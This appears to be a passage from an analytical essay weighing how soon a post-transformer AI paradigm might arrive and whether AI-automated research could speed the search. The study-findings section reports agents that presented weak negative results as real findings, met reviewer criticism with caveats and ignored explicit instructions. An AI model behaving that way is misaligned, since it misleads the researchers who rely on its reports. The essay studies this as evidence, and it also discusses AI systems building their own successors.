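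AGI may also need more than one advance. On the same assumptions, the chance of getting at least two transformer-sized advances in 20 years is (20/29)², or 48 per cent, so a wait of more than 20 years becomes slightly more likely than not. If AGI needs three, the chance of waiting that long rises to 67 per cent. Nobody knows how many it needs. Developers might fix several of the known shortfalls by refining existing methods, but Sutton's programme, for example, requires several new algorithms to work together from the start.

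Alexander considers the objection that researchers may already have made the easiest discoveries. He answers that fields attract more researchers as they grow, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant. AI has grown unusually quickly, so he treats the rule as an upper limit on the wait.

Some evidence supports the first part of his answer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. But if a steady pace requires a growing number of researchers, the pace will fall when laboratories can no longer multiply their staff. And most of the new researchers are refining language models, so the size of the field exaggerates how many people are looking for a replacement. Calling the rule an upper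 limit therefore seems too confident.

### From discovery to a finished system

A new method will take time to become useful after it is discovered. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer, and a similar lag would add five years to every estimate above. Alexander expects a much shorter lag, because developers spent most of those five years scaling up and now have the computing power. If someone found a new paradigm in 2030, he says, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly train a model the size of a human brain.

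The arithmetic supports him, at least for a method about as efficient as the brain. Erdil assumes that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 6 × 10²³ over 20 years. xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which is about 800 times as many. A new method could therefore be several hundred times less efficient than a brain and still need no more computation than xAI used for Grok 4.

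This is also a reason not to rely on the 43 years between 1967 and 2010 as a guide. A shortage of data and computing power held good ideas back in that period. A good idea today wouldn't have to wait for graphics chips to become cheap.

A new method might still have to wait for chips that suit it. A system that learned from its own actions would need environments to act in, which laboratories can't download the way they downloaded text. Engineers would also have to learn how to keep very large training runs stable with the new method.

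Alexander expects laboratories to ignore alternatives as long as language models keep improving. He thinks that if scaling stopped working, laboratories would spend a few confused months trying existing proposals, and then progress would continue. "A few months" seems optimistic, because researchers have tried most of those proposals only at a small scale, and a single large training run can take months. A laboratory that had to test four candidates one after another could easily spend two years doing so.

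Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks a new paradigm could mature much faster than the transformer did. He fully accepts that today's methods will fall short of general intelligence, and doesn't expect language models ever to found and run a billion-dollar company on their own, whatever developers add to them. But he thinks a system that learned the way the human cortex does could train from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card. He expects that once such a system was clearly on the way to AGI, making it superintelligent would take at most about two years and 30 person-years of further research.

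Byrnes's reason is that language models became useful early by imitating what people had written. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess, so most of the research would come before the system could do anything people would pay for. AlphaZero needed little extra work to go from skilled human play to far beyond it, and Byrnes expects the same of a brain-like system.

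The brain is evidence that some method of this kind works, and the genome is too small to hold a very long description of it. But a short method can still be hard to find. Byrnes acknowledges that after decades of work, neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do. He also concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have come many years earlier, though there are exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. He usually guesses that the new paradigm will arrive in 5 to 25 years, a range that includes dates before and after 2046.

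If he is right about how the method would mature, the alternatives could be close to success without having produced impressive results. Oak Lab or a university group could have nothing to show in 2035 and still build a generally intelligent system by 2037. The delay premise is therefore hard to confirm before the decades have passed.

### When the toolkit helps to look for its successor

Byrnes expects language models to help researchers find the new method only about as much as search engines and programming libraries already have. If they help much more than that, the reach premise undermines the delay premise, because AI research would be one of the valuable applications of today's methods.

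AI could have a large effect on the search even if it never does research alone. Suppose it doubles the pace, so that 20 years of research achieve what would otherwise take 40. By the rule for the transformer, the chance of no comparable advance by 2046 falls from 31 to 18 per cent. If AGI needs two such advances, the chance of not having both by then falls from 52 to 33 per cent. Two advances by 2046 would then be about as likely as one would be without the doubling.

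According to Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Altman said he would bet that somebody could find an architecture that improved on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Altman also said he would look for a "mega breakthrough" with AI's help, though Marcus inserted the words "with AI's help" into the quotation. Altman didn't claim to have found anything.

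Marcus interprets Altman's remark as a concession that scaling isn't enough. That may be right, but the remark doesn't concede a long delay, since Altman seems to think the breakthrough can be found soon. If it brought another gain as large as the 352-fold one that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for the switch from LSTMs, it would shorten the slowest case in the last section's table from 23 years to about 13.

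### What laboratories report about their own research

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on how much AI research AI already does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company rates its research and development work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. It either led or did large portions under close direction in more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

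Anthropic made these ratings with its own models from internal records such as Slack messages. They also measure shares of work, not how much faster the research goes. If the tasks Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true gain could be larger, because Claude also speeds up many tasks that people still lead.

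OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that works under human direction and can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

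People's time is becoming the scarce resource at Anthropic too. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that, by August 2026, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. They estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck there as well. Managers have responded by hiring more for judgement and less for technical expertise.

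None of this has yet produced a lasting doubling in the publicly visible pace of progress. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points more than GPT-5 had 13 months earlier. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Research could still have sped up if each point has become harder to gain, or if no released model yet reflects this summer's automation.

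*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing data come mainly from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much research AI automates. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. It concludes that a runaway acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

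### Two papers that agents could not write

The delay premise depends most on whether AI can do the kind of research that produces new methods. AI has improved very quickly on narrower work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. Success rates rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Agents have also beaten human baselines at making a small language model train faster.

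Software can score these tasks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on research that software can't score. They gave the agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, further credits for experiments, and web access. The original researchers then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

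The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, but they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings.

Kirgis and colleagues identify several causes in the agents' logs. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times and never got an acceptance. These reviewers raised many of the problems the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents also finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent, and they ignored explicit instructions, including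 those about the paper's length.

Poor agent software might have caused some of these failures, so the researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software. Nearly all the same failures appeared.

The study was small. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had six days, much less than the months the authors had spent, though the agents didn't use all their time. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the study, had already argued publicly that AI's effects will be slow. But ordinary peer review isn't a very reliable alternative. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

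The study also predates GPT-6 Astra, and better models may correct some of these faults quickly. Using too little of a budget is a simple problem. Recognising that an approach has failed and thinking of a better one is much closer to what finding a new paradigm requires, and the agents had plenty of feedback showing that they needed to do it.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

If better AI makes research faster, and faster research makes AI better, progress could speed up without any more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this feedback would have to be. In simplified form, their condition is

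a × r × c > 1

Here *a* is how much faster methods improve when research effort grows, *r* is how much a better model adds to research effort, and *c* is how much a model's score rises when methods improve.

They set a at 1, because methods and the main research inputs have both grown by about 3x a year. From data on the Epoch Capabilities Index, they estimate that c is about 6.5. So r has to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

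Their only estimate of r is rough. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had shown convincingly that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that a newer Claude model made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the threshold.

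A fourfold gain is probably an overestimate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines a risk report by Anthropic, warns that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. In METR's own survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Over the same 16 points, that would be a gain of only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

But an average over 16 points may hide a recent increase. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those eight would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In May 2026 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build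 its own successor unaided.

Staying below the threshold would also not be enough to defend the delay premise. Progress would accelerate by itself at the threshold, but even a steady doubling of the pace would make decades of delay much less likely. METR makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's risk report, because research could accelerate substantially well before AI automates all of it.

Erdil gives the main reasons to doubt that automated research would go very fast. A researcher's job is messier than writing code and thinking about results, so he doesn't expect it to be much easier to automate than other office work. Research also needs data and experiments, some of them at large scale. If laboratories did a thousand times as much thinking with the same chips, most of the new ideas would have to wait to be tested.

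In 2024, final training runs took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing and experiments took most of the rest, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Agents also take up chips that experiments could use. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

In April 2025, Erdil called his own arguments "not very strong". He still gave about a 10 per cent chance that, during the next decade, algorithmic progress would be ten times as fast for at least a few months without much growth in computing. Otherwise, he expects a large acceleration only after automating much of the economy with AI has funded far more chips and data. If he is right, the pace premise supports the delay premise, because slow adoption would also slow research.

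### Refinement and discovery

Even if AI speeds up research overall, it may do much more to improve transformers than to replace them. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains where results take little time or money to check. An agent that makes a model run faster can measure the improvement in minutes, whereas a new architecture might need an expensive training run before anyone can tell whether it is better.

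They show how this could produce a temporary spurt. Suppose two processes each account for half of the computing that a model needs, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process no longer needed any computing, the total would only halve, and progress would then stall until somebody improved the other one. Some processes also have natural limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast on the same chip.

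Faster refinement could even make a replacement harder to find. Each improvement to the transformer raises the standard a rival must meet and gives laboratories another reason to keep using it. An agent rewarded for benchmark results has the same incentive, since it will usually gain more by adjusting a good design than by starting again with an unfamiliar one.

But better tools for refinement do help with discovery in some ways. They make each experiment cheaper and let a small team build a version of a strange idea that would once have needed a dozen engineers. If Byrnes is right that the missing method can work on one graphics card, agents could test thousands of candidates without waiting for a data centre. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that an agent trying to raise a benchmark score might come across a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning after deployment,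 which are two of the abilities that sceptics think are missing.

The transformer's history suggests that a narrow test can sometimes reveal a major discovery. The transformer clearly beat the LSTM even in Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments, so an agent comparing the two would have chosen it without knowing how much its advantage would grow. Small runs would have been much less likely to show the agent the better balance between network size and data.

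However, choosing the transformer from a list of candidates is easier than inventing it. Researchers could test whether a model can invent such an architecture by training it only on material from before 2017, giving it the LSTM and a modest computing budget, and asking it for a better design. If it came up with attention, or with another design that still outperformed the LSTM at larger scales, that would be better evidence against decades of delay than any increase in the share of research that AI leads.
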